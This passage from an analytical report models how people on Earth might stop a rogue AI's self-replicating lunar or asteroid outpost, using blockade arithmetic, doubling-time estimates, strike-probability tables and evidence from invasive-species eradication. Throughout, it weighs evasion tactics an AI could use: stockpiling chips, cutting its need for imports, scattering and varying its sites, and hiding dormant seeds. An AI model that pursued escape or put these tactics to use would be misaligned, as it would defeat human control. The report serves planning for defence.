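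Chip production is the weak point of the 20-year estimate. The model sets targets for the share of its electronics the outpost makes itself (90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and 100%) instead of deriving them from the design of a chip plant. It includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories, and it assumes the first lunar chips would be cruder than Earth's. But the estimate holds only if chipmaking arrives on schedule, and the main reason given in the paper is that robots will eventually build lithography machines as easily as people do.

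### Doing without chips, or without full closure

Ellery, of Carleton University in Canada, thinks a self-copying lunar factory should not try to make modern chips. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* he says a chip plant uses about 30 complicated physical and chemical processes, and calls such plants "totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system". He would redesign the machines around materials available on the Moon. His design uses vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, instead of transistors, and devices that turn concentrated sunlight into heat and then electricity instead of solar cells. It also replaces most plastics with silicone because carbon is scarce on the Moon. In slides for NASA, Ellery reduces the materials needed to ten basic ones, which he says could supply every function of a robotic spacecraft.

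His laboratory had printed the steel layers of a motor core and tested a circuit of two artificial neurons, which steered a small robot around obstacles. It had not yet printed a complete motor or the electronic circuits. The factory would also need nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium, which are rare in ordinary lunar soil, so it would have to drill for the buried remains of metallic asteroids.

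Ellery's factory uses sodium and chlorine in its chemistry, and he would deliberately supply them from Earth as salt so that people could stop the factory from copying itself by withholding shipments. A rogue AI would have no reason to respect that limit. Lunar soil contains some sodium and, by the NASA study's figures, about 26 parts per million of chlorine, so a kilogram of chlorine would take roughly 40 tonnes of soil. Extracting it would be slow, but much easier than building a chip plant.

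Vacuum tubes could control a digger but not run the AI. Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the 1940s, had 2,400 tubes, whereas a current AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more. An outpost built Ellery's way could therefore multiply its machines while the number of computers able to run the AI stayed fixed. If the machines could not rebuild a damaged factory without the AI, only locations with one of those computers would count as sites, and an attacker might have far fewer targets than there were factories.

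Shubov is more sceptical of full self-sufficiency. He suggests that a fully autonomous factory might require technologies from coming centuries, and proposes a "guided" factory instead. People on Earth would operate a lunar factory remotely, while astronauts would operate one on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt. The factory would make simple machines from local material and import complicated ones, including turbines. He doubts that a lunar base could make solar cells, because they need semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would ship the cells from Earth and make only their glass covers on the Moon.

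A capable AI would weaken part of this case. Shubov thinks designing the equipment for shaping and assembling parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, and in his plan the crews grow with the factory. An AI that could run many copies of itself might do both the design work and the crews' work. It would still need machines to make turbines, bearings and chips, and those machines would have to come from Earth or from an industry that did not yet exist.

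### What engineers can make from lunar soil so far

Solar cells now look more feasible than Shubov expected. In 2023 Blue Origin said that its Blue Alchemist project could turn simulated lunar soil into solar cells and aluminium wire. NASA awarded the company $34.7 million to develop the system, which melts the soil and passes a current through it to separate out iron, silicon and other materials. In September 2025 the system passed its critical design review, the check that a design is ready to build and test (SatNews, 2025). The company planned an autonomous test on Earth for 2026. According to Marks (2026), in *From moondust to moon colonies*, engineers would put simulated soil into very large vacuum chambers and get a finished solar cell out without touching anything.

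Ellery reports in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (2025) that his group turned simulated lunar highland soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing.

Both projects are far from closure. Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist hits major milestone toward permanent sustainable lunar infrastructure* lists oxygen, metals, glass, solar cells and connecting wire as products, which is close to what Metzger and colleagues expect of their first generation. The list includes metals for electronics, but not chips or the reactors, robots and vacuum equipment needed to make the products. If the 2026 test succeeded completely, it would show that a factory built on Earth can make solar cells from lunar soil, but closure would also require the factory to build another factory.

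### What cutting off supplies would achieve

While the outpost still needs parts from Earth, a blockade works against every site at once, including any that people have not found. It works only if it starts before the outpost has stored enough parts to grow beyond what Earth's weapons can destroy.

The obvious objection is that a very capable AI would see the blockade coming. It could stockpile chips, or redesign its machines to use fewer of them. A stockpile only postpones the problem, though, because each doubling uses twice as many chips as the one before. If the outpost has N sets of equipment when deliveries stop, holds a stock S of imported parts, and needs an amount v for each new set, it can grow to at most N + S/v sets. That is

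log₂(1 + S/(v·N))

doublings.

The following example is also illustrative and uses the 7.7-tonne starting set of Metzger and colleagues. Their figures imply about 390 kilograms of electronics in each set, or 5% of its mass. Suppose the outpost has one set and ten tonnes of spare electronics when the blockade begins, and can make everything else. It places each new set far enough from the others to count as a separate site. As in the earlier examples, Earth has 200 weapons and can destroy 100 sites. The lower rows assume that the AI has redesigned its machines to need a tenth or a hundredth as much from Earth.

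| Imports per new set | Sets when ten tonnes run out | Doublings | Stock needed to exceed 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 kg | 26 | 4.7 | 39 tonnes |
| 39 kg | 257 | 8.0 | 3.9 tonnes |
| 3.9 kg | 2,565 | 11.3 | 390 kg |

In the top row the blockade succeeds. Even if the outpost doubles every year, it stalls after less than five years at about a quarter of what Earth can destroy. It then shrinks as its electronics wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, half the outpost would be gone in under seven years.

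In the bottom row, the blockade almost certainly comes too late. The figure of 3.9 kilograms amounts to about 200 grams for each machine with electronics. That might be enough if the outpost made its own circuit boards, wiring and casings and imported only the chips. The AI could then outgrow Earth's arsenal with 390 kilograms of chips, which might fit on a single small lander. It could also strip chips from any lunar base or lander it seized.

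The reply about stockpiles is correct, but it helps Earth only if the largest size the outpost can reach is still small enough for Earth to destroy. Cutting the imports needed per set tenfold gives the AI as many extra doublings as a stockpile ten times larger, and for a capable AI, redesigning the set may be easier than building up the larger stockpile. A blockade would work best against an outpost that still imported heavy items, such as complete robots or boxes of electronics, because those are hard to stockpile or hide. Once the outpost needed only chips, governments would have to control small packages as well as rockets.

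The AI could also use its stock to keep going until it had its own chip plant. The outpost as a whole would then no longer depend on Earth, but its factories might still depend on one another. Metzger and colleagues suggest that a single laboratory could make chips for the entire Moon and ship them to other sites. If Earth destroyed that laboratory, the remaining factories would have only their stocks, and the limits in the table would apply again. The chip plant would therefore be the most valuable target on the Moon until the AI built a second one. It might do so soon. In the model, the fifth generation, which is the first to make its own chips, also gathers material for six spacecraft that would carry a 72-tonne seed to the asteroid belt.

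## How fast the outpost could double

Once an outpost needs nothing from Earth, how long governments have to act depends mostly on how fast it doubles. Nobody has timed a factory that copies itself, so every estimate comes from a calculation or an analogy. The estimates range from about a week to two years. In the earlier example, where Earth has 200 strikes and needs two per site, a response that takes a year would be too late if the outpost doubles in less than about eight weeks.

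### What limits growth

The growth of a self-sufficient outpost depends first on how much new equipment its existing equipment can turn out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) describes the growth of off-Earth factories in these terms. Suppose each tonne of equipment makes u tonnes of new equipment a year, the outpost puts a share β of that into expansion, and a fraction δ of its equipment wears out each year. The growth rate is then

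g = βu − δ.

If a factory makes its own mass in a year, uses 80% of that output to expand, and loses 10% of its mass to wear each year, it grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year.

The outpost must meet this condition separately for each essential kind of equipment, because surplus steel cannot replace missing motors, solar cells or electronics. If it could double its furnaces every month but its motors only every year, the whole outpost would soon be doubling only once a year.

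Energy also limits how fast the outpost could double. The *energy payback time* of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if the outpost used all its energy to make new panels, its growth rate could not exceed 1 divided by the payback time. The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 times the payback time, or about seven days for this panel.

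Then there are delays, since ore in a truck and a half-built furnace produce nothing. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked out their effect in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, one of a series of posts from 2026. If an industry would grow at rate A without delays, and its output takes a time τ to become working equipment, its actual growth rate satisfies

g = A · e^(−gτ).

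A delay much shorter than the doubling time hardly matters, but a longer one becomes the main limit on growth. With a three-month delay, an industry that would otherwise double every year takes 14 months to double. One that would otherwise double every three weeks takes two months, and making its machines twice as productive only cuts that to about six weeks.

### An economy run by robots

Binder mainly asked how fast an economy on Earth could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculated the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

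*The AI industrial explosion part 1* keeps today's production methods and replaces only the workers. It assumes that a humanoid robot would cost $30,000 and earn that back in about six weeks. The economy could then grow at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in just under 11 months. Construction delays raise the doubling time to about a year. The prices of robots and computing hardly affect the result because they make up a small part of the equipment. If both cost ten times as much, and factories ran only the hours they run today, the economy would still double in just over two years.

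An automated economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Leaving these out raises the maximum growth rate to 1.15 a year, a doubling time of seven months. Including construction delays lowers the rate to 0.88 a year. The third part of the series also allows older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which is an advantage if labour is nearly free. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months.

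These fast rates depend on oil and gas. When Binder replaced fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, the maximum rate fell from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months. Power generation slowed growth because a solar power industry takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need, compared with 19 days for steelmaking. An outpost in space would have no oil or gas, so the slower rate is the better starting point.

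How fast the outpost doubles also depends on how much of its output it reinvests. Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. A rogue AI has no population to feed, so it could reinvest far more, but spending on extra computers or defences would slow its growth.

All these rates describe a mature economy with the best possible mix of industries, which takes time to reach. Binder estimated that US electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling and two for the next. This delay matters because the example window covers only the first 6.6 doublings, when an outpost is most likely to have too much of one machine and too little of another. A well-designed seed could start with a better balance, but it could hardly contain small versions of 400 industries.

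Small machines might double faster, though. A commenter on Binder's third post made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, with a doubling time of five weeks. Most of the gain came from making everything a fifth of the normal size, since many industrial processes (though not ovens or electric motors) run five times faster at that scale. The miniature shop could later build full-sized equipment. Nobody has built one, but an AI that had to launch its seed by rocket would want small machines anyway.

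### Solar power that repays its energy in days

Because power generation was the bottleneck, Binder then designed a solar power system for the fastest possible growth. The panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It lasts one year instead of 25 because, in an economy that doubles every few weeks, the material needed to make a panel last for decades is better used to make more panels. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron.

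With batteries, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about four days if factories use the power on the spot, or ten days if the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres. Binder then added the factories that make the panels, batteries and power lines, and the time needed to build those factories, and got a doubling time of 9 to 23 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, one of the designs would still double in about a month.

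The design has weak points. It relies on *perovskite* solar cells, which absorb light in very thin layers, but nobody yet makes them at the necessary scale. The batteries depend on a catalyst lasting a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how light many of the factories could be.

More importantly, this doubling time is for the power supply, and other industries might not keep up. In the version of Binder's economy that grows at a rate of 1.15 a year, making energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because the machine-tool and steel industries would then limit growth. Binder thinks better mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new power supply. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing,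 and whose limits are harder to calculate from basic physics.

### Robots and chips

Current robot production gives a rough check on how fast the outpost could double. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and annual output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with no limit on spending, and at least two years in most Western countries.

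The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require dust-free rooms, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are estimates of how fast present-day industry could respond, and an AI-run industry might respond faster. However, an outpost could not order steel, bearings or spare parts from the rest of the economy.

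Opinions differ more about chips. A commenter on Binder's first post thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by starting more plants at once. The commenter answered that the bottleneck might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

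*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* suggests that even human-level AI in humanoid bodies might raise growth in chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30% over two to three years. The machines that print patterns on chips take 12 to 18 months to deliver. A new plant also has to run wafers through thousands of steps, find the faults, adjust the process and try again. Even an AI that analysed the results perfectly would have to wait for each run to finish.

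Under Binder's delay formula, a chip industry with a 15-month delay would still double every five months if its equipment could make enough in one month to replace itself, because the industry could start many new plants while the first were under construction. If making the replacement took a year, the industry would double every 16 months. Long lead times alone do not rule out fast growth. The harder question in this disagreement is how much new equipment the existing chipmaking equipment and its suppliers can produce each month, and neither side gives a figure for an outpost.

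### Which of the assumptions hold in space

Solar panels can collect more energy in space than on Earth. Binder assumed a sunny site on Earth that receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives about 1,360 if it always faces the Sun. Ordinary silicon panels take about a year on Earth to generate as much energy as was used to make them. At that distance in space, they could do so in under two months if making them there took no more energy. In the asteroid belt, sunlight is about as strong as the average at Binder's site. An outpost away from a planet's shadow would also not need batteries for the night, which account for nearly half the energy needed to make Binder's system when factories use the power on site.

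If abundant sunlight completely removed the power bottleneck and everything else worked as it does on Earth, the doubling time of Binder's electrified economy would fall from 17 months to about five and a half months, still far longer than a week.

The Moon's surface is less favourable because the night lasts two weeks. Running a factory through the night on Binder's batteries would add 56 days to the energy payback time, compared with an added two days on Earth. It would be better to let the machines stand idle at night, which would roughly double the doubling time. Some ridges near the poles get sunlight most of the time but have limited room.

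Materials are another difficulty. About two-thirds of the mass of Binder's panel is plastic, and lunar soil is only about 0.01% carbon. The outpost would have to process more than 600 kilograms of soil to get the carbon for one square metre of panel, even if it recovered all the carbon. The cells also need iodine, lead and caesium, which are scarce on the Moon. An outpost there would probably make silicon cells instead, while one on a carbon-rich asteroid could make plastic more easily. In the Moon's vacuum, a panel would not need a moisture barrier, which accounts for nearly 30% of the energy used to make Binder's panel.

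Without air, Binder's batteries would need a supply of oxygen, and the factory could not cool its machines with fans. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* assumes that a 20-tonne lunar factory module needs two megawatts of power, about the output of a solar array 100 metres on each side. Radiating two megawatts of heat at room temperature would take roughly 2,200 square metres of radiator if both sides faced cold space, or about a fifth of the area of the solar array. Cooling therefore adds to what the factory must build but does not prevent it from growing.

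The same module shows that power might not limit a lunar factory's growth. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of steel takes 13 megajoules and making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76. If every kilogram of the module took 100 megajoules, two megawatts would supply the energy for a 20-tonne copy in 12 days, not counting the solar array. Even at 1,000 megajoules per kilogram, it would take only four months. But the machines would have to dig, refine, shape and assemble just as quickly, and the lunar factory designs described earlier are much slower, at two to ten years per generation.

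Transport would slow some outposts much more than others. A compact lunar factory would move its materials a few kilometres, much less than Binder allowed for. If an industry in the asteroid belt shipped its output between asteroids and each trip took a year, its doubling time would rise from three weeks to four and a half months, according to the delay formula. It could avoid this by keeping everything on one asteroid, but many asteroids lack some of the elements it would need.

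Nobody has shown that Binder's weekly figures carry over to space. They depend on air, cheap plastics and suppliers, which an outpost would lack, as well as on sunlight, which it would have, and short-lived designs, which it could still use. For an early outpost, a doubling time of several months to two years has more support than one of weeks.

### Whether growth would speed up

Technology would improve while the outpost grew. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, divides a future industrial boom into three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build things atom by atom. An outpost without people would have to start at the second stage.

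Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. US manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half the value of its equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and working day and night under better management would shorten that. A second method is to calculate how soon a robot could earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would need five months. But existing factories can make only so many robots, and building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper design and planning by AI then brings it back to about a year.

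Experience would then make robots cheaper. Based on cost records from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the outpost in the window example starts by doubling yearly, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, it reaches 100 sites in 4.7 years instead of 6.6. With a one-year response delay, the window then shrinks from 5.6 years to 3.7. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, the window would last only about a year. The forecast covers only robots, and Forethought notes that one type of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back everything else.

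Forethought uses animals as a guide to the eventual speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under 48 hours. It also points out that living things cannot make short-term sacrifices to build infrastructure, as an industry can, so machines might double even faster.

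The comparison with rats shows that complicated physical things can multiply quickly, but little more. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it weak evidence, because anyone can pick a different animal and get a different answer. A rat also eats food that other organisms have already made, while a lunar factory would have to start with rock, smelt metal, and make motors and chips. Binder makes a similar point about algae, which can double in a couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

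### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known timetable for building very large industry in space, as part of a study of how hard it would be to spread to other galaxies. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that launch rock into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. In this plan, a third of the sunlight collected becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into launching. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

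Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each load of rock takes five years to become working collectors. Even with that delay, the power supply doubles about every eight months on their figures, because one square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy in five years to launch the material for almost 700 more. Growth is this fast partly because the calculation includes only energy and collectors. The mines, launchers and factories would have to grow just as quickly, and the plan allows no time or material for building them.

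Heat could also slow the work. thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the power arriving at Mercury would start to melt the machinery after about two decades, which could add anything from decades to millennia to the schedule. Asteroids would pose less of a heat problem because they are spread out and cold. Overheating would start too late to matter in a military race, since the collectors would have multiplied several hundredfold within the first ten years.

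Epoch AI thinks debates about advanced AI have focused on how capable the systems will be and neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimating the time and resources required. Binder's solar design was the only public example it could think of. Armstrong and Sandberg had worked through the physics of their plan, but without assumptions about AI workers. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

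A study of the kind Epoch AI wants would have to estimate both how long an AI would need to develop a self-copying factory and how quickly the factory would then double. Even if development took ten years, the factory might double every few months once it worked. Slow development would give people more time for prevention, but it would not lengthen the window, which starts with the first site that can expand.

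### What the estimates would mean for the window

The table applies the earlier example to each estimate, assuming a constant doubling time. Only the NASA and Mercury figures describe industry in space. The Mercury doubling time is calculated from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, not stated by them.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Window with a three-month delay | Window with a one-year delay |
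|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 study | A lunar factory | 2 years | 13 years | 12 years |
| Binder, with today's solar panels | A whole economy | 17 months | 9.2 years | 8.4 years |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 1* | A whole economy, with construction delays | About 1 year | 6.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Forethought, early stage | Robots | About 1 year | 6.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Solar power from Mercury's rock | About 8 months | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
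| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | A whole economy with revised methods | 4–8 months | 2.0–4.2 years | 1.2–3.4 years |
| Forethought, comparison with rats | An animal population | 6 weeks | 6 months | Already closed |
| Commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | A miniature machine shop | 5 weeks | 4.6 months | Already closed |
| Binder's minimal solar design | The power supply only | 9–23 days | At most 2 months | Already closed |

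## How spreading to many sites affects a strike

All these windows depend on the assumption that the number of sites doubles whenever the outpost's equipment doubles. But an outpost could grow a hundredfold without leaving its first crater, or it could put each new factory at a different site. Even with the same mass, these two outposts would take very different attacks to destroy.

The factory in NASA's 1980 study is a disc 120 metres across. If 100 copies were packed side by side, they would cover a disc about 1.2 kilometres wide. Four weapons could cover that whole area if each wrecked everything within 500 metres, as in the earlier example. If the factories stood many kilometres apart, a strike would need at least 100 weapons, and every one would have to work.

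A site can rebuild the others on its own only if it holds at least one complete seed. If a seed weighs 100 tonnes, an outpost of 1,000 tonnes can have at most ten such sites. The AI could scatter the same equipment over 50 places, but each would then hold only 20 tonnes, too little to rebuild the others on its own.

### The chance of destroying every site

Suppose Earth attacks N sites and has a probability p of destroying each, and success at one site makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of destroying two sites is then p × p, and the chance of destroying all N is

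p^N.

| Chance of destroying each site | All of 10 sites | All of 50 sites | All of 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An attack that is 99% reliable against each of 100 sites leaves one site intact on average, and it will probably fail to destroy them all. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, it would need to be about 99.95% reliable against each site.

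The earlier examples assumed that two strikes were certain to destroy a site. If each strike instead has a 90% chance of success, two strikes destroy a site 99% of the time, and Earth's 200 weapons have only a 37% chance of eradicating all 100 sites. A third strike on each site would raise that to 90%, and a fourth to 99%. With only 200 weapons, Earth would have at least a 95% chance of destroying every site only if there were 62 or fewer. An outpost that doubles every year would reach 62 sites about eight months before it reached 100, so the window for a strike would close that much sooner.

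If each strike has a 90% chance of destroying its target, Earth needs only one more strike per site to have the same chance of destroying an entire outpost with ten times as many sites. Earth can therefore make up for unreliable weapons by building more of them, provided that the failures are independent and Earth knows where all the sites are.

If Earth checked the results between strikes, it would need about 130 weapons instead of 400 to attack 100 sites with the same 99% chance of success. Rather than firing four weapons at each site, it could fire one at each, see which sites survived (about ten), and fire three more at each of those. The later weapons would have to arrive before the survivors could build replacements elsewhere, and arriving in time is easier on the Moon than in the asteroid belt. Observers would also have to identify the survivors correctly. If they mistook one surviving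 site in ten for a dead one, the chance of eradication would fall to 36%, about the same as if Earth had fired two weapons at every site without checking.

### Weaknesses that sites share

Strikes on the sites of a self-copying outpost would probably not succeed or fail independently, because the factories would be copies of one another. A weapon that can wreck one can probably wreck the rest.

Uncertainty about p, the chance of destroying a given site, helps the attacker if all the sites share the same p. It makes destroying every site more likely than if p were known to equal its average. Suppose a weapon has a 90% chance of working against the factory design, in which case it destroys all 50 sites, and a 10% chance of destroying none. Each site still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 50 is 90%, rather than the 0.5% it would be if each site's outcome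 were independent. If p is instead equally likely to be 80% or 100%, it still averages 90%, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 50%.

However, it also makes repeat strikes less useful. If a weapon fails because its designers misjudged how the factories are built, more weapons of the same type will fail too. Earth would do better to attack in several different ways. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) describes how New Zealand got rid of the possums on Kapiti Island by combining traps, poison and trained dogs, which put every possum at risk from at least one of them.

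The AI could vary its factories so that no single weakness affected them all. But then it would have to develop several designs and stock different spare parts for each, and it could no longer rely on neighbouring sites to support each other.

### Sites nobody has found

More weapons do not help against a site that nobody knows about. If Earth has a 95% chance of finding each of 100 sites, and destroys every site it finds, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.6%. On average five sites survive, and they grow back to 100 in 4.3 doublings, while a single survivor would take 6.6 doublings.

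The search for near-Earth asteroids gives some idea of how long it takes to find a whole population of objects in space. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. According to Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, astronomers now know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. They have found about 95% of those wider than a kilometre, but only about 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, and about 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres. NASA's 120-metre factory would fall in the last size range.

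Even these percentages are uncertain, because nobody knows the totals. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) estimates that there are about 30,600 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, and that astronomers had found 36% of them. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) puts the total at 22,800. In February, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, gave a figure of about 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026).

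New telescopes will speed up the search but won't complete it. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile has started a survey that should discover millions of asteroids (Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*). But *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) predicts that the survey will find only 72.7% of asteroids at least 140 metres across whose orbits pass close to Earth's. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects heat. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) simulated a five-year search for asteroids that pass near the Sun. In the simulation, the telescope found over 90% of those a few hundred metres wide, but a much smaller share of those 50 metres wide.

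An outpost could also go unnoticed on an asteroid that astronomers have already found. They have catalogued about 1.5 million small bodies in the solar system, nearly all of them only as points of light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, notes that nobody has observed the vast majority of the solar system at high resolution.

A rogue AI's sites could be harder to count than asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that undiscovered asteroids are probably "known unknowns", with orbits much like those already found, which lets astronomers estimate how many they have missed. An AI that wanted to hide would not place its sites at random, so the sites people had found could be a poor guide to the rest.

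### Why a working factory is easier to find than a rock

A running factory gives off heat. Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey*, call waste heat an inevitable side effect of work and suggest that active mining on an asteroid could show up as unexplained infrared light.

By a rough calculation, the heat would be obvious after ten doublings. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark asteroid 140 metres across absorbs about 20 megawatts of sunlight and gives it off as heat. The 20-tonne factory module described earlier needs a solar array about 100 metres on each side, which absorbs about 13 megawatts. A single module would raise the asteroid's heat by more than half, but astronomers might conclude that the rock was larger than they had thought. After ten doublings, the arrays would give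 off as much heat as an asteroid between three and four kilometres across. Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, so a new one would stand out, and a natural asteroid would not keep doubling in brightness.

The Moon is easier to search. At night its surface cools to about −170°C, and a machine at room temperature radiates about 65 times as much heat per square metre as the ground around it. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has also photographed the surface in enough detail to show Neil Armstrong's bootprints. But people have never looked at most of the orbiter's more than two million images, according to Haqq-Misra and colleagues, who recommend searching them with software. For other solid bodies, they propose first ruling out structures larger than ten metres, which would take images with a resolution of three metres or better. Only a handful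 of searches for technology in the solar system have taken place.

Old traces are less helpful. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* concludes that it would be hard to tell an asteroid processed by machines from one altered by natural events. A site that had shut down would also give off no waste heat.

A site that has shut down is not growing. The AI can also keep a spare seed dormant, but once it puts the seed to work, the seed becomes easier to detect with every doubling. A dormant seed could still defeat an attempt at eradication, because people could not be sure that none remained. They would have to keep watching for years and keep weapons ready in case a seed started up.

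### Evidence from invasive species

People have often tried to destroy every member of a population that grows back, and their attempts show which conditions make success likely. Besides the three conditions given earlier, Bomford and O'Brien list three more that determine whether eradication is worth attempting. People must be able to detect the animals when few remain, eradication must bring more benefit than continuing control, and it must have enough political and public support.

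Removing the last few animals can cost more than removing all the rest. Hunters took 12 years to clear feral goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of about 29 square kilometres. The goats that survived each year's cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat, which doubled their birth rate. The last five goats cost $10,000 each to remove, and finding the final one took 1,000 days of hunting. Bomford and O'Brien quote a warning that an operation that kills 99% of the population "is a failure" if the aim is eradication.

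A population can recover even after almost all of it has been killed, as happened with the rats on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. In 2011 conservationists dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on the island to eradicate them, at a cost of about £1.5 million. Staff on the island saw no rats for three months, but a visitor saw one four months after that, and the population then recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, estimated from the rats' genes that 60 to 80 had survived. If the population was about as large before the poisoning, the bait killed around 99.9% of it. The survivors' descendants showed no resistance to the poison, so the same bait might have killed the survivors too if they had eaten enough of it.

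The same kill rate would give a 90% chance of destroying every site if the outpost had only 100. Rats are hard to eradicate partly because there are so many of them. Even so, Amos and colleagues cite 719 attempts to eradicate rodents on islands, of which 80% succeeded.

Eradication succeeds less often as an invasion spreads. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of harmful weeds in California. Officials counted a weed as eradicated after three consecutive years without a plant.

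| Area of infestation | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Average work hours where eradicated | Average work hours where still under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 hectares | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | None eradicated | 42,751 |

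In the three successful cases that covered more than 100 hectares, less than one hectare needed treatment. Weeds scattered thinly over a wide area could therefore still be cleared, as long as there were few of them and people could find them.

In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (2012), Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues found a similar pattern in 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, about half of which succeeded. The success rate was 66.7% for infestations below 4,905 hectares and 32.5% for larger ones. Among the larger infestations, campaigns that began within 11 months of the problem being noticed succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 15.2% for later ones. The gap between small and large infestations may be somewhat exaggerated, since unfinished campaigns counted as failures and large ones presumably take longer.

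How fast a species spreads can matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, large rodents that breed fast but do not travel far. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed much more slowly but disperse widely. Bomford and O'Brien cite the ecologist Michael Usher's view that dispersal explains the difference. By the same logic, an outpost that doubled every year in one crater might be easier to destroy than one that doubled every two years but put each new factory on a different asteroid.

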